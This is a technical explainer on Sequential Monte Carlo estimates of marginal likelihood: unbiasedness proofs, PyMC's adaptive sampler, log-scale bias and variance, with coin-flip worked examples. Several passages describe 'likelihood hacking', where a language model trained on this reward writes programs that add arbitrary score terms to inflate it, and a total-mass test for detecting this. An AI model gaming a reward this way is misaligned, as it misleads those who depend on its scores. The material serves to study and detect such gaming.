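# Sequential Monte Carlo estimates of marginal likelihood and their reliability as a training reward

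## Marginal likelihood, particles and rewards: the background

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a family of simulation algorithms for fitting statistical models. Besides an approximate fit, an SMC run returns an estimate of the model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the observed data after averaging over everything the model leaves unknown. Statisticians also call this number the evidence and use it to compare models, though for most models nobody can compute it exactly.

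The logarithm of the estimate can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a system tries different outputs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues trained a language model to write small statistical models as computer programs, using each program's SMC score as the reward (*Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, 2026). Such training is useful only if programs with higher scores are reliably better statistical models.

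### The marginal likelihood

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, π(x), which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities x before any data come in. Its likelihood, L(x), is the probability of the observed data y if the unknowns had the value x. Multiplying the two and rescaling the product so that it totals 1 gives the posterior, the distribution over x in light of the data. The constant in that rescaling is the marginal likelihood:

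Z = ∫ π(x) L(x) dx

So Z is the average of the likelihood over the prior. For continuous data it is a density and can be larger than 1.

The marginal likelihood Z can be computed exactly for three flips of a coin whose chance of heads, p, is unknown and has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. A particular sequence with k heads has likelihood p^k (1 − p)^(3 − k), and integrating this over p gives Z = k!(3 − k)!/4!. Z is therefore 1/4 for three heads or three tails, and 1/12 for each of the six mixed sequences. The eight values sum to 1, as they must for a probability distribution over datasets.

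A rival model in which the coin is fair has no unknowns and gives every sequence Z = 1/8. The uniform-prior model is ahead by a factor of two after three heads, while the fair coin is ahead by a factor of 1.5 after two heads and a tail. This ratio of marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, which *Likelihood Level Adapted Estimation of Marginal Likelihood for Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) describes as a common basis for Bayesian model selection. Multiplying the prior odds between two models by the Bayes factor gives their posterior odds. Z does not automatically favour the more flexible model, because each model's values of Z must sum to 1 over the eight sequences. The uniform-prior model gives higher values than the fair coin to all-heads and all-tails, so it must give lower values to the other six sequences.

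In practice people work with log Z, measured in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.718 in probability. For three heads, the uniform-prior model has log Z = −1.39 and the fair coin has −2.08, a gap of 0.69 nats.

Z has a simple formula in the coin example because the prior and the likelihood fit together algebraically, which happens in few realistic models. Approximating Z on a grid with ten points per unknown takes 10^20 evaluations for a model with twenty unknowns, and nearly all of them fall where the likelihood is negligible. The difficulty of computing Z has led to a literature of its own, which *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020) reviews at length.

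### From importance sampling to sequential Monte Carlo

Since Z is an average, it can be estimated by sampling. Importance sampling draws N samples from a convenient distribution and gives each sample x a weight equal to π(x)L(x) divided by that distribution's density at x. The mean weight estimates Z. If the samples come from the prior, each weight is the likelihood L(x).

Suppose the data are three heads and four draws from the uniform prior are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their weights are the cubes, 0.008, 0.125, 0.343 and 0.729, and the mean weight is 0.301. The exact marginal likelihood is 0.25. More draws would bring the estimate closer, but the last draw already holds 60% of the total weight.

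Importance sampling breaks down on bigger problems because the weights become too uneven. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019) explain in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* that the variance of the estimate generally grows exponentially with the number of unknowns in the sequence, and that one normalised weight soon approaches 1 while the rest approach 0. In their example, which uses five guesses and a sequence of only six steps, a single guess ends up with almost all the weight.

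SMC breaks the jump from prior to posterior into a series of smaller jumps. It needs a sequence of intermediate distributions that ends at the posterior, and it carries forward N weighted guesses, called particles. One step goes as follows:

1. Propagate: extend or move each particle at random.
2. Weight: compute for each particle an incremental weight, the factor by which its importance changes between the previous distribution and the current one.
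3. Resample: draw N new particles from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Poor particles tend to vanish, good ones get copied, and every survivor starts the next step with equal weight.

The SMC estimate of the marginal likelihood, Z-hat, is a by-product of the weighting. At each step the algorithm takes the mean of the N incremental weights, and over T steps it multiplies the means together:

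Z-hat = ∏ₜ [ (1/N) Σᵢ wₜⁱ ], with t running from 1 to T and i from 1 to N

Here wₜⁱ is the incremental weight of particle i at step t. Each mean estimates the ratio of the current distribution's normalising constant to the previous one's, and when these ratios are multiplied, everything except the final constant cancels. With three heads arriving one at a time, the exact ratios are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, the model's predicted chances of heads after zero, one and two heads. Their product is 1/4.

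The gain from resampling can be large. Naesseth and colleagues ran ten particles on a model of a hidden random sequence and recorded the average log-probability per step of the sequences the particles represented. Without resampling, this average fell from −2.76 at 10 steps to −9.86 at 40, while with resampling it fell only from −2.47 to −2.77.

Resampling also adds noise, because it replaces a weighted set of particles with a random selection from it. Many implementations therefore resample only when the weights have become uneven. This is usually measured by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. It equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. A common rule is to resample when it drops below N/2. For the four coin draws above, it is 2.18 and the threshold is 2, so they would not be resampled.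 If the algorithm skips a resampling, the particles enter the next step with unequal weights, and the plain mean in the formula has to become a weighted one. Naesseth and colleagues warn programmers that constant factors in the weights cancel during normalisation but are needed to compute Z-hat.

The choice of intermediate distributions depends on the model. SMC began in the early 1990s as the particle filter, a method for tracking a hidden state that changes over time, such as the position of a moving object seen through noisy measurements. The filter adds observations one at a time. The simplest version, the bootstrap filter, propagates each particle by simulating its next state from the model's dynamics, and the incremental weight is the likelihood of the newest observation. Particles that are identical after resampling soon differ, because the filter simulates each one's next state independently.

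A coin's bias p does not change over time, so if the algorithm only weights and resamples, no new value of p can appear after the initial draw. A long run of flips then leaves many copies of a few old guesses. SMC samplers, which *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (Dai, Heng and colleagues, 2020) sets out for statisticians, fix this by moving the particles with Markov chain Monte Carlo. These moves are small random changes, typically controlled by an acceptance rule so that they leave the current distribution unchanged, and they spread the copies out again.

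An SMC sampler can still take in data one observation at a time. The common alternative is tempering, which uses all the data from the start but weakens their influence. The distribution at step t is proportional to π(x) L(x)^λₜ, where the exponent λ rises from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the posterior). If the moves preserve the current distribution, the incremental weight is L(x)^(λₜ − λₜ₋₁). This weight depends only on the particle's position before the move, so the algorithm can weight and resample first, then move the resampled particles apart.

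On the coin, a first step to λ = 1/2 gives the four draws weights of p^1.5 and an effective sample size of 2.94, up from 2.18 with the single jump, because a smaller step leaves the weights more even. Dai and colleagues describe a standard way to choose the steps automatically. At each stage, the algorithm finds the exponent that makes the effective sample size equal a preset fraction of N, and it moves straight to λ = 1 if doing so would keep the effective sample size above that threshold. Tempered samplers suit models with fixed parameters, including the coin and most regressions.

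### The estimate as a reward

Karwowski and colleagues work with probabilistic programs, which are ordinary code with extra commands for drawing random quantities and observing data. The uniform-prior coin model needs two such commands in PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian modelling. One draws p from a uniform distribution, and the other declares the observed flips to be tosses of a coin with bias p. The paper uses this program as its honest baseline.

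In their main experiment, the policy (the model being trained) is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small language model. For each prompt, they draw a coin's bias from the uniform distribution and flip the coin three times. At each training step, the policy writes 160 programs for each of five prompts. SMC with 500 particles then estimates log Z for every program that runs, using the same three flips for all programs from one prompt. This estimate is the reward. Programs that fail to run have no effect on the update.

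Policy gradient methods use only the reward's value, so training does not require differentiating through the SMC run. These methods compute how to change the policy's parameters to make a given program more likely, then scale a step in that direction by the program's reward. Averaged over many samples, these steps increase the expected reward. Subtracting from the reward a baseline that does not depend on the program leaves the average step unchanged and makes the steps less noisy.

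The group-relative version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, as *DeepDiver* (2025) explains. An output's advantage is positive if its reward is above the average and negative if it is below. GRPO does not need to train a second network to predict rewards, which is its main practical difference from the older algorithm PPO. Suppose three programs are scored on three coin flips that all land heads: the uniform-prior model (−1.39), the fair coin (−2.08) and a program that fixes the bias at 0.9 (−0.32). Their mean is −1.26, so their advantages are −0.13, −0.82 and +0.94. The update makes the third program more likely and the other two less likely.

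Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as in the formula in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this division makes the advantages larger when the rewards in a group differ little. If all the programs in a group are equally good, their rewards differ only because of SMC noise, which the division scales up to a standard size. Karwowski and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide. Both versions cancel only errors that shift every log estimate in the group by the same amount.

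A rise in this reward is good news only if several separate conditions hold. One is that Z itself is the right goal. Karwowski and colleagues prove that for proper models it is, on average, because the expected log Z over fresh data equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over datasets lies from the true one. In the coin experiment, the experimenters draw the bias uniformly, so the true probability of each of the eight sequences is known to be either 1/4 or 1/12, and the honest program matches these probabilities. Its average reward is −1.94 nats, against −2.08 for the fair coin, and no proper program written without seeing the flips can do better in the long run.

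The policy must not see the flips here because the coin experiment computes its reward on the training data, whereas the paper's general protocol scores programs on held-out data. A policy that could read three heads in its prompt might write a program that fixes the bias at 1. That program would be a proper model with log Z = 0, the highest value any proper model of coin flips can reach, but it would be useless for predicting another coin.

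It also matters whether the program defines a proper model. Probabilistic programming languages let a user add arbitrary terms to the log-score. If a program adds log 10 to the coin model, every Z becomes ten times larger, three heads get a "probability" of 2.5, and the reward rises by 2.3 nats although the fit is unchanged. The check is whether the total data mass M, the sum of Z over all possible datasets (an integral if the data are continuous), equals 1. M is 1 for the original program and 10 for the modified one. Karwowski and colleagues call it likelihood hacking when a program whose M is not 1 is used to raise the reported score. Adding particles does not prevent this, because SMC would be correctly estimating the inflated Z.

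The remaining condition is that Z-hat is close to Z. Two runs on the same program and the same flips generally return different estimates. Z-hat is unbiased, so with fixed settings its expected value over repeated runs is exactly Z, but the policy receives the logarithm of the estimate from a single run.

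## Why the estimate is unbiased before the logarithm is taken

Z-hat is unbiased for any number of particles, provided that certain settings, which the proof identifies, do not depend on the particles. This condition matters in practice because popular software, including PyMC's sampler, tunes some of these settings during the run.

### One step, then two

If importance sampling draws from a distribution with density q, the expected weight w(x) of one draw is

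E[w(x)] = ∫ q(x) · [π(x)L(x)/q(x)] dx = ∫ π(x)L(x) dx = Z

The density q cancels in the expectation of each weight, leaving Z, so the mean of N weights also has expectation Z. This only requires q to be positive wherever π(x)L(x) is, since otherwise the draws would never fall in part of the region that contributes to the integral.

Suppose a bootstrap filter starts from the prior and has two observations, y₁ and y₂. The first weight of particle i, w₁ⁱ, is the likelihood of y₁. Z-hat is the mean of the first weights times the mean of the second weights. These two means are dependent because the second generation of particles descends from the first, so the expectation of Z-hat can't be found by multiplying their expectations.

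The solution is to hold the first generation fixed and average only over what happens afterwards. Let h(x) be the expected second weight of a particle whose parent is at x. Each resampled particle is a copy of particle j with probability w₁ʲ / Σₖ w₁ᵏ, so the second mean has the expected value Σⱼ w₁ʲ h(x₁ʲ) / Σₖ w₁ᵏ. The first mean is Σₖ w₁ᵏ / N. When the two are multiplied, the sum of the weights cancels:

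E[Z-hat | first generation] = (1/N) Σⱼ w₁ʲ h(x₁ʲ)

The right-hand side is an ordinary importance sampling average without resampling. Its expectation is the integral of π(x) p(y₁ | x) h(x), which is Z, the probability of both observations.

The four coin draws from earlier (0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) illustrate the cancellation. Suppose the coin lands heads twice. The first weights are the draws themselves, with mean 0.575. The expected mean of the second weights is the sum of the squared draws divided by the sum of the draws, 1.59/2.3 = 0.691. The product of the two means, 0.3975, is the expected value of Z-hat over all possible resamplings of these draws. It is exactly the mean of the four squares, which importance sampling would give without resampling. A particular resampling will usually give a different value. For example, if it keeps 0.5, 0.7 and two copies of 0.9, the second mean is 0.75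 and Z-hat is 0.431.

*Graphical model inference* (2019) gives the induction for more steps. It defines fₛ(x) as the expected product of all incremental weights after step s for a particle at x, with f_T = 1 at the last step T. It defines Qₛ as the product of the mean weights before step s, times the mean of wₛ fₛ at step s, so Q_T is Z-hat. By the same cancellation as above, the expected value of Qₛ given everything up to step s − 1 is Qₛ₋₁. All the Qs therefore have the same expectation. Q₁ is a one-step importance sampling average with expectation Z, so Z-hat also has expectation Z.

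The same argument covers tempered samplers, where Markov chain Monte Carlo moves replace the model's dynamics. The proof requires the moves to leave the current tempered distribution unchanged, but they don't have to work well. Even a move that left every particle in place would satisfy it. Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017) note in *Filtering Variational Objectives* that annealed importance sampling, which is tempering without resampling, also gives an unbiased estimate even if the particles never reach equilibrium. Poor moves make the estimate noisier without changing its mean, Z.

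### The whole run as one importance sample

Maddison and colleagues sketch a second proof, which treats everything random in an SMC run as a single draw u from a density g(u). The aim is to find another density f(u) over the same random quantities such that Z-hat = Z · f(u)/g(u). The expectation of Z-hat is then Z times the integral of f, which equals Z because a density integrates to 1.

For a single step, f is easy to find. Imagine a procedure that picks one of the N slots at random, puts a true sample from the posterior in it, and fills the other slots with draws from q. Nobody can run this procedure when the posterior is unknown, but it has a density:

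f = (1/N) Σⱼ [π(xʲ)L(xʲ)/Z] ∏ q(xⁱ), with the product over all i other than j

The ordinary procedure has the density g = ∏ q(xⁱ) over all i. Dividing f by g leaves (1/N) Σⱼ w(xʲ)/Z, which is Z-hat/Z.

With several steps, the imaginary procedure becomes conditional SMC, which retains the whole history of one posterior sample and lets the other particles evolve around it as usual. Most terms in the two densities cancel, and the important difference is in the resampling. The ordinary filter picks the retained particle as a parent with probability w/Σw, while conditional SMC assigns it a slot with probability 1/N. The ratio of these probabilities contains the mean weight (1/N)Σw, and Z-hat is the product of these mean weights. Naesseth and colleagues give a fuller version that also tracks each particle's ancestry.

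The second proof shows that the marginal likelihood estimate from an SMC run is a single importance weight, regardless of the number of particles. The expected value of this weight is the true marginal likelihood, but the estimate from any one run can be far from it.

### Which settings may depend on the particles

The estimate is unbiased under many resampling schemes. The proof in *Graphical model inference* requires only that the expected number of copies of particle j is N times its resampling probability, and that this probability depends only on the current and earlier particles. The copies do not have to be independent, so systematic resampling, which uses one random number to place N evenly spaced pointers along the stacked weights, is allowed. For example, if one of four particles has 30% of the weight, it gets one or two copies, and 1.2 on average.

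Resampling only when the effective sample size is low also keeps the estimate unbiased. *Graphical model inference* treats a skipped resampling step as a special case where every particle has resampling probability 1/N, gets exactly one copy, and keeps its old weight. Maddison and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the second proof. The decision whether to resample at each of T steps divides the possible runs into 2^T regions, and the resampling schedule is fixed within each region. *Some Contributions to Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Option Pricing* (2016) has a separate proof for the case where the copies are independent draws.

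*Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2018) warns that any adaptation may destroy unbiasedness, such as resampling only when a criterion is met, choosing the next distribution during the run, or tuning the moves to the particles. The proofs above show that the estimate remains unbiased under the first of these when the criterion uses the current weights, but the other two can introduce bias.

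The two-step proof relies on h(x) depending only on one particle's position. The decision to resample does not change h, but choosing a temperature from the particles does, because each particle's weight then depends on where all the others are, and the expectation no longer reduces to an integral over one particle. Tuned moves cause the same problem. A filter's proposal distribution, however, can be tuned on earlier generations, because the weight divides by the proposal density and the density cancels, as q did above. The weights in a tempered sampler contain no such term for the moves.

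A toy example shows the bias. An unknown has two possible values. The good value has prior probability 1/4 and likelihood 1, and the bad value has prior probability 3/4 and likelihood 1/4, so the marginal likelihood is Z = 0.4375. The sampler uses two particles and chooses temperatures that keep the effective sample size at 1.8 or more. Its moves are perfect, meaning they redraw each particle independently from the current tempered distribution.

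- Both particles good (probability 1/16): the weights are equal, so the sampler goes straight to λ = 1 and returns 1.
- Both bad (9/16): it again goes straight to λ = 1 and returns 0.25.
- One of each (6/16): it stops at λ = 1/2, where the mean weight is 0.75. The second mean weight is 0.7 on average, so the expected estimate is 0.525.

The overall average is 0.400, about 9% below Z. The average would be 0.4375 if every run stopped at λ = 1/2, or if no run did. If the good value has prior probability 3/4 instead, Z is 0.8125 and the adaptive average is 0.839, so the bias can go in either direction.

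*On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (Beskos, Jasra and colleagues, 2013) proves, under some assumptions, that when the temperatures or the moves adapt, the estimate still converges to Z as the number of particles N grows, and its errors approach a normal distribution. *Towards Automatic Model Comparison* (2013) acknowledges that the estimate can be biased under adaptation, and cites this result as formal support for adapting anyway. But the result concerns the limit of large N and does not bound the bias at 500 particles. Anyone who needs an exactly unbiased estimate can run the sampler once adaptively, save the temperatures and move settings, and run it again with those values fixed, as *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo* suggests.

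### What PyMC's sampler does

The policy in the coin experiment writes its programs in PyMC, which has its own tempered SMC sampler. According to the source code of PyMC (2024), the particles start as draws from the prior, 2,000 of them by default, and then go through a series of stages. Each stage has four parts:

1. The code sets the next exponent λ by the effective-sample-size rule described earlier, with half of N as the threshold. It adds the logarithm of the mean incremental weight to a running total, which ends up as the log estimate.
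2. It resamples systematically, at every stage.
3. It tunes the moves. The default method fits a multivariate normal distribution to the particles and proposes new positions from it.
4. It moves the particles, accepting or rejecting each proposal. It repeats this until the correlation between the particles' current and starting positions has stopped falling appreciably.

PyMC's documentation lists the thresholds in the first and last parts as user settings, but the sampler checks both against the current particles. The temperatures, the proposal and the number of moves therefore all adapt, and the unbiasedness proofs do not cover this sampler. The theorems of Beskos and colleagues do not strictly cover it either, because they assume independent draws in resampling, though it would be surprising if this difference changed the conclusion.

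The sampler needs little adaptation on the coin problem. For the uniform-prior program and a mixed sequence of flips, moving directly from prior to posterior leaves an effective sample size of about 73% of N. This is above the threshold, so the sampler takes a single step, which is plain importance sampling from the prior. For three heads, a direct move leaves only 44%, which is below the threshold, so the sampler uses one intermediate distribution, near λ = 0.80.

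PyMC users can add arbitrary score terms with `pm.Potential`. The sampler's code splits a program's log-score into a prior part for the unknowns and a data part, and only the data part goes into the weights. A potential can therefore change the reported marginal likelihood only if it enters the data part. Potentials appear to do so, since Karwowski and colleagues observed rewards above zero for programs that use them. The sampler draws its starting particles from the prior without any potential, and its code suppresses the warning PyMC would otherwise give about this.

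A potential acts as extra likelihood. A constant term c adds (λₜ − λₜ₋₁)c to the log estimate at stage t, and these increments sum to c. So the log 10 added to the coin model earlier raises the reward by log 10 in every run.

### Two limits on overestimation

Z-hat is never negative, and this limits how often an unbiased estimate can be much too large. Suppose Z-hat is at least e^a times Z with probability r. Those runs alone contribute at least r e^a Z to the average, and the whole average is only Z. So r is at most e^(−a), which is Markov's inequality:

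P(log Z-hat ≥ log Z + a) ≤ e^(−a)

The probability of an overestimate of 3 nats or more is at most 5%, and the probability of one of 10 nats or more is at most 1 in 22,000. This bound holds for any model and any number of particles. The bound is weaker for the best of many candidates. Among 160 programs, the chance that at least one is overestimated by *a* nats or more can be as high as 160 e^(−*a*), which drops below 5% only when *a* is above about 8.1. For an adaptive sampler whose average Z-hat is 3% above Z, as in the second toy case, the bound must be raised by 3%.

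The other limit holds in every run, but only for discrete data. If the program has a proper likelihood for such data, L(x) is a probability and cannot exceed 1. A tempered incremental weight is L(x) raised to a nonnegative power, so it cannot exceed 1 either. The mean of the weights at each stage and the product of those means are therefore also at most 1, so the log estimate is never above zero. This argument does not use unbiasedness, so it also holds for PyMC's adaptive temperatures and tuned moves.

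Karwowski and colleagues argue that a reward far above zero implies a Z above 1, which no proper model of coin flips can have. This inference holds even though the reward is only an estimate of Z, which could in principle be too high, because the ceiling prevents noise in a tempered sampler from pushing a proper program's score above zero. However, a score below zero does not show that a program is proper. The program that adds log 10 has Z = 10/12 for each mixed sequence, so it looks legitimate on six of the eight possible sequences, with a log score of −0.18.

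For continuous data there is no such ceiling, since L(x) is then a density. A measurement with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.01 has a peak density of about 40, which is a log density of 3.7 nats, so a proper model that predicts many such measurements well can have a large positive log Z. Recording lengths in metres instead of millimetres also adds 6.9 nats per observation without otherwise changing the model.

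### Errors in a single run

Neither limit stops an estimate from being much too low. Suppose the likelihood is 1 on a region with prior probability 1/10,000 and one in a billion everywhere else, so that Z is almost exactly 0.0001. Importance sampling with 500 draws from the prior misses the region in 95% of runs and returns one in a billion, which is 11.5 nats too low. In nearly all the remaining runs, exactly one draw lands in the region and the estimate is 0.002, about 20 times too high. The estimator is unbiased because these errors average out, but no run gives an estimate close to Z. Markov's inequality is nearly tight here, since it allows an overestimate of this size in at most 5% of runs and one occurs in 4.9%.

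In a real problem, the size of the error depends on the variance of Z-hat. *Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2024) notes that this variance generally has no tractable formula, because resampling makes the particles interact and the moves make successive steps correlated. Taking the logarithm also introduces a downward bias.

Kitagawa (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Noisy Log-Likelihoods Evaluated by Particle Filters*, ran a particle filter 100 times at each of several drift variances, using a simple model of a drifting quantity whose log-likelihood can be computed exactly. With 1,000 particles, the log estimate had a standard deviation of 1.19 nats at a drift variance of 0.010 and 1.03 nats at 0.015. The exact log-likelihoods at those two values differ by only 0.06 nats, so comparing one run of each would identify the better value only slightly more often than chance.

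## Theory of the error in the log estimate with few particles

Suppose an importance sampler uses two particles, and each weight is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, so Z is 0.5. Z-hat is then 0.9 in a quarter of runs, 0.5 in half and 0.1 in a quarter. Its mean is 0.5, equal to Z, but the mean of log Z-hat is −0.949 nats while log Z is −0.693, so the log estimate is too low by 0.255 nats on average.

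The gap arises because the logarithm is concave, so an underestimate lowers it more than an equally large overestimate raises it. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate of 0.9 is 0.59 nats too high on the log scale, while an estimate of 0.1 is 1.61 nats too low. The noisier the estimate, the further its logarithm falls below the true value on average.

### The downward bias and the half-variance rule

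The graph of the logarithm lies below each of its tangent lines. The tangent at Z gives

log Z-hat ≤ log Z + (Z-hat − Z)/Z

The last term averages to zero over runs because Z-hat is unbiased, so E[log Z-hat] ≤ log Z. This is Jensen's inequality, and the two sides are equal only if Z-hat never varies. Maddison and colleagues call the expected logarithm of any unbiased positive estimate of Z a Monte Carlo objective, and the inequality makes every such objective a lower bound on log Z. For an adaptive sampler, the upper bound on E[log Z-hat] is log E[Z-hat]. In the earlier toy case, adaptation raised the mean of Z-hat from 0.8125 to 0.839, so the average log estimate could exceed log Z by at most 0.032 nats.

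A series expansion gives the size of the bias. Let Δ be the relative error, Z-hat/Z − 1. Then

log Z-hat − log Z = log(1 + Δ) = Δ − Δ²/2 + Δ³/3 − Δ⁴/4 + …

The mean of Δ is zero and the mean of Δ² is the relative variance of Z-hat. If Δ is small enough that we can ignore powers above the second, the bias of log Z-hat is about minus half the relative variance.

With two particles, Δ is 0.8, 0 or −0.8 and the relative variance is 0.32, so the rule gives a bias of −0.16, while the actual bias is −0.255. Much of the difference comes from the fourth and sixth powers of Δ, which contribute −0.051 and −0.022. The odd powers cancel by symmetry. With ten particles and the same weights, the rule gives −0.032 and the actual bias is −0.036, which is close enough for the rule to be usable.

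Maddison and colleagues prove a version of the rule with an error term of the order of the square root of the sixth central moment of Z-hat. For an average of N independent weights with a finite sixth moment, this term shrinks like N^(−3/2), faster than the bias itself, which shrinks like 1/N. The proof also requires the mean of 1/Z-hat to stay bounded as N grows, which excludes estimators that are too often very close to zero, where the logarithm is large and negative.

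The coin model violates that requirement if the sampler uses a single particle. After three heads, a draw p from the uniform prior has weight p³, and the mean of 1/p³ is infinite. The mean log weight is −3, which is 1.61 nats below the true log marginal likelihood of −1.39, while the rule gives a shortfall of 0.64. With four or more particles, 1/Z-hat is very large only when every draw is near zero, which is rare enough that its mean is finite.

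When Z-hat is a plain average of independent weights, adding particles either tightens the bound or leaves it unchanged. Maddison and colleagues caution that this does not hold for every Monte Carlo objective, though under mild conditions the bias still approaches zero as the number of particles grows.

### Errors in the coin example

We can use the half-variance rule to estimate how accurate the reward is for the honest coin program. Suppose the sampler draws N values of p from the uniform prior and averages their likelihoods, which are the weights. For three heads, the mean weight is 1/4 and the mean squared weight is 1/7. The relative variance of one weight is therefore (1/7)/(1/4)² − 1 = 9/7, and that of Z-hat is 9/(7N). To first order, the standard deviation of the log estimate is the square root of Z-hat's relative variance, and the bias is minus half that variance. For two heads and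 a tail, the mean squared weight is 1/105 and the relative variance of one weight is 13/35.

| Flips | Relative variance per particle | Standard deviation, N = 500 | Bias, N = 500 | Standard deviation, N = 10 | Bias, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 9/7 | 0.051 | −0.0013 | 0.36 | −0.064 |
| Mixed | 13/35 | 0.027 | −0.0004 | 0.19 | −0.019 |

With 500 particles, the bias and standard deviation are both much smaller than the 0.69 nats that separate the uniform-prior model from the fair coin after three heads. PyMC's sampler uses one intermediate temperature for three heads, which would lower the standard deviation slightly, to about 0.045, if its moves were perfect. With ten particles, the standard deviation for three heads is about half of that gap. The rule is also less accurate with so few particles, since higher-order terms change the bias from −0.064 to about −0.07.

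The fair-coin program has no unknowns, so all its weights are equal and its reward has no error. Averaged over datasets, the honest program's true advantage over it is 0.14 nats. The bias reduces this advantage by less than 0.001 nats with 500 particles and by about 0.04 nats with ten. With one particle, the fair-coin program scores higher, because its reward is −2.08 and the honest program's mean reward is −3 whatever the flips.

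The same arithmetic applies to the test for likelihood hacking. Karwowski and colleagues estimate the total data mass M by running SMC on each of the eight sequences, and flag a program if the estimate of log M is more than 0.05 from zero. The tolerance allows for SMC and numerical error. For the honest program, with 500 prior draws in each of eight independent runs, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.019. The tolerance is 2.7 times that, so the test would wrongly flag the program less than 1% of the time. With ten particles, the standard deviation would be 0.13, and the test would wrongly flag it about 70% of the time.

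### Long sequences of observations

Three flips are an easy case. To see what happens with T observations, suppose that at every step the incremental weights have relative variance v, independently of the other steps. Without resampling, a particle's total weight is a product of T independent factors. The mean square of each factor, relative to its squared mean, is 1 + v, and these numbers multiply, so the relative variance of Z-hat is

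[(1 + v)^T − 1]/N

With resampling at every step, Z-hat is a product of T means, and each mean has relative variance v/N. If each step's particles are fresh, independent draws from the correct distribution, the relative variance becomes

(1 + v/N)^T − 1

The two formulas agree for T = 1 but diverge quickly as T grows. For v = 0.5 and T = 50, reducing the relative variance to 1 takes about 640 million particles without resampling and 36 with it.

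*Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* derives a general formula that also covers resampling at only some steps. It shows that resampling more often can cut the required number of particles exponentially, though the gain shrinks once resampling is frequent. The derivation assumes independence between particles and between steps, and moves good enough to make each particle a true draw from the current distribution. The paper says these assumptions are not expected to hold in practice. Its formula also leaves out the noise that resampling adds, so thirty-six particles is a best case.

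For large N, the second formula is close to exp(vT/N) − 1, which depends on T and N only through their ratio. Bérard, Del Moral and Doucet (2013), in *A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants*, proved a result of this kind without assuming independence between steps. If T and N both grow while T/N approaches a constant α, then

log Z-hat − log Z → normal with mean −s²/2 and variance s², where s² = ασ²

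Here σ² is the variance that each observation contributes in the long run. The error of Z-hat follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed.

The mean and variance are linked this way because Z-hat is unbiased, so Z-hat/Z has mean 1. If the log error is normal with mean m and variance s², then Z-hat/Z has mean exp(m + s²/2). Setting this equal to 1 gives m = −s²/2. This is the half-variance rule again, but s² is now the variance of the log estimate and doesn't have to be small.

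The proof expands the logarithm at each step. The mean weight at one step has a relative error of about 1/√N, which contributes a linear term and a squared term to the log estimate. The linear terms vary in sign. Their sum over T steps has a variance of order T/N, and a central limit theorem makes it normal. The squared terms also sum to order T/N, but there are so many of them that their total barely varies from run to run, and this total produces the bias. The cubic terms contribute only about T/N^(3/2), which vanishes in the limit.

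Keeping the same accuracy on a series twice as long therefore takes twice as many particles. The filter also has twice as many steps, so the total work grows with the square of T. In the drifting-quantity experiment described earlier, the log estimate had a standard deviation of 1.19 nats with 1,000 particles. The theorem implies a bias of about −0.71 nats in that case, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 nats would take roughly 140,000 particles.

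The bias is s/2 times the standard deviation, so noise is the larger problem unless s exceeds 2. In *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter*, Kitagawa (2026) writes that the variance remains the main obstacle to finding the best parameters even after the bias is corrected.

A different limit holds T fixed and lets N grow. The log error then becomes normal around zero with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√N, and the bias becomes negligible by comparison because it shrinks like 1/N. Dahlin and Lindsten (2014), in *Particle filter-based Gaussian process optimisation for parameter inference*, rely on this limit when they model the log estimate as the true value plus normal noise. They acknowledge that the logarithm introduces a bias, and their test on 1,000 runs did not reject normality. The test checks only the distribution's shape,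 so it would not detect a shift in its centre. This shift is only 0.005 nats when s = 0.1 and hardly matters, but when s = 1 it is 0.5 nats and only 31% of runs overestimate Z.

### What the log-normal theorem assumes

For a particle at position x, let h(x) be the expected product of all its remaining incremental weights, divided by the average of that quantity over the current population. This ratio measures how well a particle at x is likely to explain the rest of the data compared with its peers. Bérard and colleagues show that, in a stationary model with ordinary resampling, the per-observation variance σ² is the variance of h. If h is the same at every position, it makes no difference which particles the sampler holds, and the estimate has no error.

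Their theorem needs this variance to stay under control as the series gets longer, and two of its assumptions serve that purpose:

- At every step, the largest possible incremental weight divided by the smallest is below a fixed constant.
- The model forgets its past exponentially fast. Two particles that start in different places soon have nearly the same distribution, once the data they pass through are taken into account.

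There is also a technical condition on how the particles' transitions depend on the population, but it follows from the other two conditions under ordinary resampling. Finally, the average variance per step must converge to a positive limit.

The assumption on the weights is strict. Normally distributed measurement error violates it if the hidden state can be arbitrarily far from the observation, because the likelihood then has no positive minimum. The coin violates it too, because the likelihood of heads approaches zero as p does. Bérard and colleagues believe that weaker conditions would be enough, but that the proof would be much more technical. Violating the assumption is therefore no reason to expect the result to fail on a well-behaved filter.

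Forgetting matters more. A coin's bias is fixed, so without moves, a particle at p = 0.2 and one at p = 0.7 assign different probabilities to every future flip, and the spread of h grows with the length of the series instead of levelling off. Moves that carry particles across the whole distribution restore forgetting, but slow moves restore only part of it.

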